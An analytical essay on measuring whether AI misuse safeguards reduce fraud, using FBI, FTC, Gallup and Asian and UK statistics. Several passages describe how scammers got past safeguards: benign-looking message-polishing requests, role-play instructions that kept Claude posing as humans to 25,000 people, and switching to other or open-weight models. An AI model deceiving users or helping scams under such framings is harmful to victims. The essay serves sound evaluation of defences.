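# Using fraud and incident statistics to judge whether AI misuse safeguards work

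## What would show that an AI safeguard reduced fraud?

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid customers to use them for crime, and they back the rule with technical measures known as misuse safeguards. They train models to refuse criminal requests, filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Fraud looks like a good place to test whether these safeguards work, because police forces, regulators and banks already count it and much of its harm is financial. But the benefit of a safeguard is the losses it prevents, and those don't appear in fraud reports.

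Suppose a scammer asks a chatbot for a romance-scam script, with messages to win a stranger's affection and a story about a hospital bill at the end, and the chatbot refuses. The refusal can protect people's savings only if the scammer can't get the script by rewording the request or find equal help elsewhere. The scam must then reach fewer people or work less well on those it reaches. As a result, fewer victims must pay, or they must pay less.

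### Where the chain can break

Real requests for help with a romance scam rarely look like the one above. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. The compounds practise "romance-baiting", in which scammers chat with a target in a friendly way for weeks, then push them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform. Workers used ChatGPT to polish their tone, translate, and draft the next reply from a pasted chat history. A request to make a message sound warmer doesn't reveal the scam, so a model has no reason to refuse it.

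The same team ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three filters that OpenAI, Google and Meta offer to software developers, and none of the filters correctly flagged a single one. Meta's filter did much better on another kind of fraud, flagging 97.6% of conversations from tax scams, which are full of threats and deadlines.

A developer that monitors whole accounts has more evidence than those filters, which checked one message at a time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps on the company's Claude models. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people on a service that the studio advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions read like ordinary companion role-play, and refusal training did almost nothing to stop the scheme,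 with Claude staying in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. Anthropic's investigators found the network and banned its accounts, but only after the personas had reached those 25,000 people.

A scammer stopped by a safeguard can get the same thing done another way, which is called substitution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case involving propaganda rather than fraud. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but status reports that the user later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. Scammers can also replace AI with people. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for automated access to a model, so a scam compound that loses its chatbot can use its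 workers instead.

A safeguard that makes a scammer's messages worse may not reduce what the scammer earns, because the messages may not be what limits the scam. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men, and judged that targeted social media ads had done much to attract its targets. More broadly, OpenAI believes that how a scam reaches people plays a significant part in its success, regardless of how much the scammers use AI.

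Payment is the step furthest from the chatbot. In one compound division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building, and across the interviews insiders said that senior people took over to extract the money. There is still some evidence that AI help in the earlier stages matters. In a study by Gressel and colleagues, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, without being told that one was an AI agent. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app; 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human. But installing a harmless app doesn't require giving up any money, the human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and the researchers do not treat the result as a forecast of money lost.

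Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, calls the events that lead from an AI system's deployment to an injury a "chain of harm", and counts the injury as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. An investigator can trace such a chain back from a victim, but can't do the same for a fraud that a refusal prevented, because there is no victim.

### Kinds of safeguard, and three claims about them

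Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a set that they expect leading companies to use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, check each request before it reaches the assistant and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer suspends and then bans customers who repeatedly make suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. The developer also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and retrains its systems to resist them.

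Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its refusals, and the developer then has no account to close. Stricter safeguards also risk blocking legitimate use. Hoffmann points out that models lack the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail against writing phishing emails will probably block some innocent emails too.

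People who say that a safeguard "works" may mean that the model refuses, that offenders get less useful help, or that victims lose less. These are separate claims, but evidence for one is often presented as if it settled the others. Refusal is easy to check, because a developer can send the model a batch of criminal requests or read its own logs. The usefulness of the help is harder to measure, because it depends on what the offender could have got from a search engine, a rival model or a colleague. The extra success that a model gives an offender over those alternatives is its uplift, which a refusal rate does not measure. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which presents the UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, argues that one refused prompt reveals little about what a model would provide over a longer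 conversation. Tests of a model also cannot show whether victims lose less, which requires data on real people and their losses.

Enforcement figures do not show whether a safeguard reduced fraud. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. That total covers breaches of all the company's rules, including those on which countries may use Claude, and a single offender can hold many accounts. A ban on one known gang is more informative but still not enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company closed the accounts of a Cambodia-based network after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages pointed to hundreds of targets and to individual losses of thousands of dollars, which OpenAI could not verify. The network's total takings are unknown, and without a figure for what it took while it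 had ChatGPT, nobody can say how much less it took afterwards.

### The loss prevented

The quantity that would settle the matter is the difference between what victims lose and what they would have lost over the same period without the safeguard. That second, unobserved state of affairs is the counterfactual. The difference can be broken into parts:

loss prevented = L × a × m × b × (1 − s)

| Term | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
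|---|---|---|
| L | Money victims would lose if there were no safeguard | Reported fraud losses, adjusted for unreported fraud, plus a comparison that stands in for the counterfactual |
| a | Share of L from AI-assisted fraud, in which the offender used AI at some stage | Complaints that mention AI, police investigations, interviews with offenders |
| m | Share of that AI-assisted loss in which the offender would use a safeguarded model | Developers' records, seized devices, interviews with offenders |
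| b | Share of the loss involving safeguarded models in which the safeguard denies the offender the help | Attempts by testers to get round safeguards, logs of refusals and bans |
| s | Share of the blocked loss that happens anyway, through another model, another tool or no AI | What offenders do after a refusal or a ban |

Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole product. A model could refuse every criminal request and still prevent no loss if every refused scammer found an equally good substitute.

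The shares are measured in money, and shares of cases can be a poor guide to them. Romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each. A safeguard that stopped many clumsy phishing texts but missed one scam compound would look much more effective by number of frauds than by dollars lost.

Uplift enters through s rather than as a separate term. AI-assisted fraud includes cases in which the AI was not needed, such as when a scammer has a chatbot correct the grammar of a message that would have fooled the victim anyway. If a safeguard blocks that request, the victim still pays, so the loss belongs in s. If the scammer's substitute for the AI is less effective but still works to some extent, only the part of the loss that still occurs belongs in s. For this reason, s probably matters more than any other term, but a developer is badly placed to see it because blocked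 offenders who leave no longer appear in the developer's logs.

Both a and m describe a world with no safeguard, but investigators collect their evidence with one in place. If refusals push scammers towards open-weight models, the measured share using safeguarded models falls, and the safeguard appears to have had little misuse to prevent. Deterrence causes a similar error in b, because a scammer who never opens an account for fear of a ban loses the model's help, just as one who is refused does, but doesn't appear in any log.

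The available evidence on m comes from small, specific groups. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, and they described strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. This suggests that m was high in those compounds at the time. But the researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the result cannot be generalized to all fraud. Offenders also mix models. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so it is unclear how much of the takings to assign to any one developer's safeguards.

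### What capability tests and safety cases measure

Most published evidence about safeguards comes from tests of models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that such tests cannot measure risk by themselves. A risk assessment identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates the damage when it does. A capability test identifies the hazard and gives some information about its frequency, but it doesn't show whether criminals will adopt the tool or how much harm those who do can cause. Adoption depends on how much the tool saves them, how far it lets them scale up, how easy it is to use and whether it helps them get past existing defences.

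Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Several studies had shown that language models write persuasive phishing emails, but they suspected that writing was not what held phishers back. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. If Herley is right, a test of how convincing an AI-written email is may measure the wrong skill. In early 2025 they judged that few criminals had adopted the technology, which now looks outdated given what the compound interviews and the dating apps have since shown. Their argument about method does not depend on that judgement. The later cases came to light through interviews and investigations, and a capability test could not have revealed them.

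A safety case is more ambitious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. For misuse, the argument may be that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or that safeguards prevent bad actors from accessing that ability.

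Clymer and colleagues work through an example of the latter kind. A red team, meaning people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long this takes, adding time for the bans that real offenders would suffer. The times feed an "uplift model". Experts estimate how many people attempt the crime each year, how much time they are willing to spend, how the chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success does. Hours spent evading safeguards are hours not spent on the crime, so fewer attempts succeed. The model's output is

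U = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

where R is the expected harm per year. If U stays below a chosen threshold, the developer can argue for releasing the model.

This is a sensible way to make a release decision, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one, to be revisited as threats change. But U is not the loss prevented, which in the same notation is R(unsafeguarded assistant) − R(safeguarded assistant). U can be small because the safeguards are strong, or because the assistant would have added little harm without them. In the second case, the safeguards prevented almost nothing. The inputs are also expert judgements and red-team results, not observed losses. Clymer and colleagues call their approach a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

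The example would also need to be rebuilt for fraud. It concerns novices who each spend at least two weeks on one attempt at large-scale harm, and it holds the number of attempts per year fixed. Scam compounds employ trained staff who make huge numbers of small attempts, and much of AI's value to them is that it lets them make more.

### Why rising fraud does not prove that safeguards fail

The loss that victims actually suffer is what remains after the prevented part comes off:

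actual loss = L × (1 − a × m × b × (1 − s))

Official figures capture part of the left-hand side. They can rise because L rises, even if the safeguard removes the same fraction as before or a larger one. Suppose more scammers use AI, so that L and a both rise while the other terms stay the same. The losses suffered and the losses prevented then both grow, so reports of record fraud and record prevention could both be correct.

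Falling totals are also hard to interpret. Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked at whether phishing counts changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that had given away web domains. An analyst who saw only the totals could have credited that drop to ChatGPT's refusals.

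## What do official fraud figures say about AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has taken reports of online crime from the public since 2000, and its figures for 2025 are the first to count complaints that mention AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. Of those complaints, 22,364 (about 2.2%) carried the new "AI Related" label, and they accounted for $893 million (about 4.3%) of the losses.

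The 4.3% figure is not a sound estimate of a, the share of fraud losses in which the offender used AI, partly because of how IC3 turns complaints into totals but mostly because the FBI defines the AI tag so loosely.

### How a complaint becomes a statistic

Victims file a complaint through a form on IC3's website, describing the crime and any payments. Where appropriate, analysts review it and add a crime type and an "adjusted loss". The FBI gives no formula for the adjustment, though staff convert foreign currencies when they can and try to remove duplicate losses when someone files twice. The FBI also does not make clear whether they subtract money that banks later freeze at its request. The frozen money came to $679 million in 2025, equal to about three-quarters of the losses tagged as AI-related.

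Each complaint gets one crime type, even when two would fit. The FBI defines romance fraud by the victim's belief in a relationship, and investment fraud by false information that leads someone to buy. Romance-baiting from the scam compounds meets both definitions, and the FBI discusses it under cryptocurrency investment fraud. So if a safeguard stopped chatbots from helping scammers court their targets, the benefit might appear in the investment fraud figures, with little change in the romance fraud figures.

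Once a complaint has a crime type, staff can add one or more descriptors, which record the tool or medium involved. Of the complaints with the AI descriptor, 7,623 also had the cryptocurrency descriptor, and those accounted for $659 million in losses. Adding the AI losses to the cryptocurrency losses, or to the losses for any crime type, therefore counts some of the money twice.

The FBI warns that crime types and losses can change as investigations proceed, and the 2025 report contains a small example in its two sets of tables for complainants aged 60 and over. In the later set, tech-support fraud has one more complaint and $149,200 more in losses, while threats of violence has one fewer complaint and $149,200 less in losses. Someone probably reclassified a single complaint between the two sets.

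Other shifts are too large for that explanation. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, yet those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A nearly seventeenfold rise in one age group while the total fell looks more like a change in how people fill in the form or how staff sort the complaints than a move by scammers to older targets. The FBI doesn't explain the rise. Anyone who used the phishing figures to judge a safeguard would first have to rule out that kind of change in the data.

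The figures also arrive late. The FBI released the 2025 report on April 6, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, and nearly all its tables cover the whole year. If users of the dating apps that ran on Claude in April 2026 complained to IC3, their losses will appear in an annual report in 2027 at the earliest, combined with everything else victims reported in 2026.

### What the AI tag includes and misses

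The FBI applies the tag when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The definition doesn't require that the offender used AI, that an investigator checked, or that AI contributed to the loss. For example, a complaint qualifies if it mentions investing in an "AI trading bot" that doesn't exist, even if the scammers wrote every message themselves. A complaint also qualifies if the victim wrongly guesses that a strange voice on the phone was an AI clone.

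Some complaints with the tag aren't about fraud. They include 1,764 cases of extortion, 763 of harassment or stalking and 95 threats of violence. Another 63 concern intellectual property and account for $10.1 million in losses, or 38% of the losses IC3 recorded for that crime type. The FBI doesn't describe these complaints, but an author's complaint that an AI company had copied a book would fit both the crime type and the tag.

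The tag also undercounts AI use, because it misses every victim who didn't notice any. A scammer who uses a chatbot to translate a message or make it sound warmer leaves no sign of AI for the target to report. The FBI compares the $632 million of investment losses that carried the tag with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. This is probably right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the gap would be the same if the remaining scammers had used no AI.

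The scam-compound interviews are better evidence. Every insider who was asked about AI reported using ChatGPT. Cryptocurrency investment fraud caused $7.2 billion in reported losses in 2025, and the FBI attributes it largely to similar compounds in Southeast Asia. If even a quarter of that money went to scammers who used ChatGPT as those insiders did, AI-assisted losses from this one scheme would be $1.8 billion, nearly three times all the investment losses with the AI tag.

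The true figure for AI-assisted losses depends heavily on the recognition rate, the share of AI-assisted frauds in which the victim realises that AI was used. Suppose that every victim who realises it says so, and that no complaint mentions AI wrongly. If the recognition rate, weighted by money, is 25%, then $893 million of tagged losses implies $3.6 billion of AI-assisted losses among reported crimes, or 17% of the IC3 total. If the rate is 5%, the estimate rises to $17.9 billion, or 86%. Complaints in which AI was only the bait would lower both estimates, and because nobody knows how many there are, $893 million isn't a reliable minimum.

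Other organisations have read much more into the tag. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, which the definition does not support. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The federation's estimate for all online crime is about 7.1 times the FBI's total, and $893 million multiplied by 7.1 is $6.3 billion, so its AI figure appears to be the tagged losses scaled up for unreported crime. This scaling may account for victims who never complained, but it does not correct for those who complained without noticing the AI or who mentioned AI that the offender never used.

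### The tag by type of crime

Investment fraud dominates the money. It makes up 19% of the complaints with the AI tag and 71% of the losses.

| Crime type | Complaints with AI tag | Losses with AI tag | Share of all losses for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
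| Confidence or romance | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 2.4% |

The last column can't show which criminals use AI most, because it depends on both how often they use it and how often victims mention it. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. An accountant who receives a fluent email from a fake chief executive has no reason to suspect a chatbot, so criminals could be using AI heavily even with a share of 1%. Investment fraud may score high partly because the term "AI" helps to sell fake investments. It may also score high because some victims later realise that a celebrity video was AI-generated. The FBI describes scammers using such videos to promote fake investment clubs.

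Victims probably recognize the use of AI more often in distress scams than in most other fraud. The caller uses a cloned voice to imitate a relative who claims to be in trouble, and the victim usually finds out soon afterwards that the real relative is safe. But the FBI puts losses from these scams at just over $5 million, which is well under 1% of all losses tagged as involving AI.

Complaints with the AI tag have an average loss of about $40,000, against $20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the larger share of investment cases among tagged complaints, so it doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Within some crime types, tagged complaints have lower average losses. Tagged romance complaints average $30,000, compared with $40,000 for all romance complaints, and tagged tech-support complaints average $34,000, compared with $45,000 for all tech-support complaints.

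A fairly small number of people also account for much of the total. Complainants aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints with the AI tag but reported 39% of the losses, or $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each. If a few hundred such victims mentioned AI one year and not the next, the total would change by tens of millions of dollars even if scammers did nothing differently.

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The types listed for the AI tag add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves 8,868, or 40%, unaccounted for. These missing complaints represent about $95 million, or 11% of the losses. IC3's figures for all crime have a similar gap, with 24% of complaints and 3% of losses missing from the list of types. The FBI does not explain either gap. The missing complaints can't simply be miscellaneous, because the list already includes "Other". The gap in the AI figures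 is even harder to explain, because the FBI says staff can apply a descriptor only after choosing a crime type. Until the FBI explains it, small differences between types in the number of AI complaints deserve little weight, though the loss figures are more complete.

### How the tag can rise while AI-assisted fraud falls

There is no earlier AI count to compare with 2025, so the first trend will appear when the FBI publishes its figures for 2026. People will be tempted to read it as a verdict on AI developers' safeguards. What the FBI will actually have measured is

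tagged losses = R × q + F

where R is the reported loss from AI-assisted fraud, q is the recognition rate weighted by money, and F is the loss in complaints that mention AI although the offender didn't use it. The formula assumes that victims who recognise AI always mention it. Here is an invented case in which F is zero:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported losses from AI-assisted fraud (R) | $1,000m | $800m | −20% |
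| Recognition rate (q) | 25% | 35% | +10 points |
| Losses with the AI tag | $250m | $280m | +12% |

If losses from AI-assisted fraud fall by 20%, perhaps because safeguards improved, but the share of those losses recognised as AI-assisted rises from 25% to 35%, the official figure goes up by 12%. With the same fall in losses, any recognition rate above 31.25% would raise the official figure.

The tagged figure can also fall while actual AI-assisted losses rise. If those losses grew by 20% while more convincing fakes cut the recognition rate from 25% to 18%, the tagged figure would fall from $250 million to $216 million. A developer could then cite the 14% drop as progress.

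Dividing tagged losses by total losses doesn't correct for changes in how often AI use is recognized. Those changes affect the tagged losses but not the total, so they also change the 4.3% share.

There are good reasons to expect q to change. In September 2025 the FBI and the American Bankers Association's foundation published a guide to help people spot deepfakes, which are AI-made videos, images or recordings that imitate real people. If the guide works, more victims will mention AI and the FBI's count will rise. News coverage and analysts' growing familiarity with a new label could have the same effect. F can change as well, because a boom in AI shares gives scammers who sell fake investments a reason to put "AI" in the names of those investments.

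To correct for this, the FBI would need to estimate the recognition rate separately for each year, for example by having investigators check a random sample of complaints for AI use, whether or not the victim had mentioned it. The 2025 report contains no such estimate.

### What other agencies record

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, also counts fraud reports. Its Consumer Sentinel Network collects reports from the public and nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies and companies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, up from 2.6 million the year before, with losses of $15.9 billion. An FTC official linked part of the rise in losses to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

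AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans, compares FBI and FTC figures in *New FBI Report*. The FBI covers internet crime and the FTC covers consumer scams in general, but their data overlap, so the totals can't be added together. Reported losses rose by 26% at the FBI and by about 27% at the FTC, but the overlap makes that agreement weaker confirmation than two independent counts would give. Both agencies also rely on victims to report their losses, and Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey that Americans lost more than four times what they reported to the FTC. The FTC's headline figures break down losses by type of scam, age and payment method. The only AI figure in AARP's comparison comes from the FBI.

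Singapore has more recent figures. Police there recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of 2026, down 14.4% from a year earlier, and losses fell 17.9% to S$410.6 million, according to Xinhua's *Singapore scam, cybercrime cases fall 17.9 pct in H1* (2026). Chua reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026) that eight in ten victims handed over the money themselves. A chatbot could help a scammer persuade victims to do this, but the police don't record whether one did.

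Singapore's police do not track how many reports involve deepfakes, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), a reply to a member of parliament. Telling whether content is AI-generated usually takes detailed forensic work, which many investigations don't need and which may be inconclusive. Police can order online services to block scam content whether or not AI produced it, so they have little operational reason to find out. They weren't counting deepfake scams in 2024 either, according to the ministry's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams* (2024).

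Hong Kong police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud, a narrow category, since 2023, and had received three cases by the end of May 2024, according to the Hong Kong government. From January to May 2026, police recorded 11,565 technology crimes with losses of HK$2.07 billion, but no deepfake scams, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026).

Hong Kong's scammers may still have been using AI when the count was zero, because the category covers fake faces and voices and would miss a fraud run with chatbot-written messages. Even for deepfakes, there are too few cases, and the sums vary too much, to show a trend. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest single case in the first nine months of 2025 was a deepfake fraud of HK$145 million, which made up 2.6% of all fraud losses in that period. Adding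 or removing one such case would greatly change the annual deepfake total. Hong Kong also counts cases differently from the FBI. In a December 2024 reply, the Hong Kong government counted a dating and investment syndicate as one case, though it targeted people in several parts of Asia and involved more than HK$360 million. The FBI's IC3 would have counted each victim who complained separately.

Hong Kong police don't break down blackmail cases by whether AI was used. The government explained in 2026 that this is because AI is a tool for committing the offence rather than a category of crime. The FBI also treats AI as a tool, but its staff can use descriptors to record a tool alongside the crime.

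Hong Kong's overall fraud figures changed little in the first half of 2026. Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港上半年罪案按年跌1.5% 釣魚騙案升六成* (2026) gives 20,613 cases, down 0.7%, and losses of HK$3.51 billion, down 0.8%. Within those totals, phishing cases rose 61% while phishing losses fell 29%. A safeguard aimed at phishing would therefore seem to have failed if judged by the number of cases but succeeded if judged by losses.

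The year before, losses in Hong Kong had fallen more steeply, by 11.3% to about HK$8.1 billion, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* from the police's Anti-Deception Coordination Centre. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% that same year. A chatbot that refuses to write a scam script does so wherever the intended victim lives, so safeguards are a poor explanation for the difference. Local causes, such as banks' checks on transfers, police work and people's willingness to report, probably explain more of it.

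## How much fraud goes unreported, and how does that distort trends?

Most people who lose money to a scam never report it to the agencies that publish the official totals, so those totals understate losses. Changes in the reporting rate, the share of frauds reported to an agency, are a bigger problem for judging a safeguard, because they can make official losses rise or fall when the actual amount of fraud hasn't changed.

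### What victims told Gallup

Researchers have to survey the public to count victims who never report the fraud. Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults for the Stop Scams Alliance between January 8 and February 18, 2026. They belong to a probability panel, whose members Gallup picks at random, mostly by dialling random phone numbers, instead of accepting volunteers. The survey defined a scam as being deceived into losing money. Card skimming and identity theft counted only if the criminal had tricked the victim personally.

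In a Gallup survey, 5.8% of US adults said they had lost money to fraud in 2025, which corresponds to about 15 million people. Gallup multiplied that share by the adult population (267 million) and the average loss ($4,371) to estimate national losses of about $68 billion. Losses reported to the FTC totaled $15.9 billion.

Victims were not silent about these scams. In 79% of cases they told somebody, most often a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%). But only 18% of scams reached state or local police, and only 13% reached the FTC or federal law enforcement. The federal figure depends heavily on the size of the loss:

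| Loss | Share reported to the FTC or federal government |
|---|---|
| Under $125 | 3% |
| $125 to $1,999 | 11% |
| $2,000 or more | 20% |

Gallup's $68 billion estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The median scam cost $500, while the mean, including scams on other members of the respondent's household, was $5,578, so a few very large losses make up much of the total. Roughly 300 respondents were victims themselves, and each represents about 50,000 people, so one more respondent with a $300,000 loss would have added around $15 billion to the estimate.

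The reporting rates come from a slightly larger group, the 472 respondents who described a scam on themselves or someone in their household. Only 59 of those scams had been reported to the FTC or the federal government. It makes sense that people report larger losses more often, but the exact percentages could be off by several points.

A bigger sample would not remove other errors. Gallup did not verify the accounts, and some victims will have forgotten a scam, hidden it or never noticed it. Each respondent described only the household's most costly scam of the year, which lowers the total. The funders include JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association's foundation, AT&T, Meta and the dating-app company Match Group, though Gallup says the findings are its own. These funders have a more obvious stake in the questions about where scams start and who should stop them than in the national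 total.

Gallup also asked whether the scam had involved AI or a deepfake, and 12% of respondents said yes. This is well above the 2.2% of FBI complaints that carry the AI tag, perhaps because Gallup asked every respondent. Like the tag, the survey misses any AI that victims didn't notice. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so a second survey would have to find about 17% or more for us to be confident that the share had risen.

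### From reported losses to a national total

Other estimates start from complaints and multiply them. In a report to Congress, the FTC (2025) used one set of complaints to estimate that the true cost of fraud in 2024 was between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion.

The reporting rates behind the range come from work by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used the agency's own court cases, where records name the customers of a fraudulent company, and checked which of them had complained. Across nine cases, the average reporting rate was 2.0% where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% where it was higher. For the upper estimate, the FTC divided reported losses by those rates:

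$154 million ÷ 0.020 + $12.6 billion ÷ 0.067 ≈ $196 billion

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported to the FTC. For the lower estimate, the agency assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained:

$154 million ÷ 0.020 + $791 million ÷ 0.067 + $11.8 billion ≈ $31 billion

The gap of about $165 billion comes entirely from different assumptions about the reporting rate for large losses. Gallup's 20% rate for losses of $2,000 or more suggests that the true rate lies between the two assumptions, though its interviews covered few very large losses. Gallup's rate may be higher than Raval's partly because a survey counts only people who know they were cheated, while a company's customer records also include people who never realised it.

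The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) estimates 2025 fraud losses at $148.2 billion by applying a single reporting rate to all losses. The rate comes from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey of 51,200 adults, in which 14% of fraud victims had reported to the authorities. Dividing reported losses by 14% multiplies them by about 7.1.

The federation's description of this estimate as conservative is doubtful. The 14% is the share of incidents reported, but the method treats it as the share of dollars reported, an assumption the federation states openly. If victims report large losses more often, the share of dollars reported is higher and the multiplier should be smaller. The FTC's $15.9 billion is 23% of Gallup's $68 billion, although victims reported only 13% of scams to federal agencies. At a rate of 23%, the federation's method would give about $90 billion.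 Another error lowers the estimate, because the 14% includes victims who go to the local police, and many of them never file a complaint with the FBI.

| Estimate | Year | Starting point | Share of losses assumed reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, lower | 2024 | Complaints | 2.0% under $1,000; 6.7% from $1,000 to $10,000; 100% above | $31.3bn |
| FTC, upper | 2024 | Complaints | 2.0% under $1,000; 6.7% above | $195.9bn |
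| Consumer Federation of America | 2025 | FBI complaints | 14% | $148.2bn |
| Gallup | 2025 | Survey answers | None needed | $68bn ($33bn–$114bn) |

The estimates also cover different things. The FBI's figure includes losses by businesses and losses from crimes such as ransomware. Without those crimes, the federation's estimate drops to $125.6 billion. Gallup counted only adults who lost their own money to deception.

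Surveys differ from one another for the same reason. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025) analysed a survey of 3,812 US adults, 33% of whom had experienced fraud in the previous year, more than five times Gallup's figure. That survey asked about anyone who "takes or tries to take your money", with or without deception, so it included stolen card details and failed attempts. Its estimate of unrefunded losses was $42.7 billion, less than Gallup's total but within its margin of error.

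For judging safeguards, the size of total losses matters less than how they change over time. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the total by multiplying the FBI's reported losses by 7.1. Because it used the same multiplier for 2024 and 2025, its estimate rose by 25.8%, exactly as much as reported losses, and adds no information about the trend.

### What a moving reporting rate does

Reported fraud is actual fraud multiplied by the reporting rate, r. From one year to the next,

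reported year 2 ÷ reported year 1 = (actual year 2 ÷ actual year 1) × (r₂ ÷ r₁)

If r stays the same, the last fraction equals 1, so the percentage change in the agency's figures is correct however low the reporting rate is, even if the agency hears of only one fraud in eight. This is the best argument for using complaint data.

If the reporting rate r changes, recorded fraud changes in proportion, even when actual fraud stays the same. A rise from 13% to 15% would make the agency record about 15% more fraud (15 ÷ 13 ≈ 1.154). If a new safeguard cut actual fraud by 10% that year, reports would still rise by about 4%. The safeguard would have to prevent more than 13% of all fraud before the official figure fell.

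Small changes in the reporting rate are hard to detect. Complaints to the FBI rose by 17.3% in 2025. An increase in the reporting rate from 13% to 15.2% would be enough to produce that rise, and it is smaller than the margin of error on Gallup's 13%. Neither the complaints nor a single survey of this size can therefore rule out that fraud was flat in 2025.

For AI-assisted fraud, changes in the recognition rate add to the distortion. If the reporting rate rose from 13% to 15% and the recognition rate from 25% to 30%, tagged complaints would rise by 38% even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

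### A survey that repeats

The UK, unlike the US, has a large official survey that has asked about fraud in a comparable way for years. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales visit households and ask people aged 16 and over about crimes in the previous 12 months, including those they didn't report to the police. The survey has covered fraud since the year to March 2017, with a gap during the pandemic.

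The survey and the complaint figures can move in opposite directions. The Office for National Statistics estimated that fraud rose by 31% in the year to March 2025, from 3.2 million incidents to 4.2 million. Over the same period, offences recorded by Action Fraud, the national reporting service at the time, fell by 4% to 299,046. Recorded offences therefore fell from about 9.7% of the survey's total to about 7.1%. The two sources don't cover exactly the same victims or months, so those percentages are not true reporting rates, but the drop is large. An analyst with only the Action Fraud figures might have concluded that AI safeguards, or anything else introduced that year, had reduced fraud, even though the survey estimated a rise.

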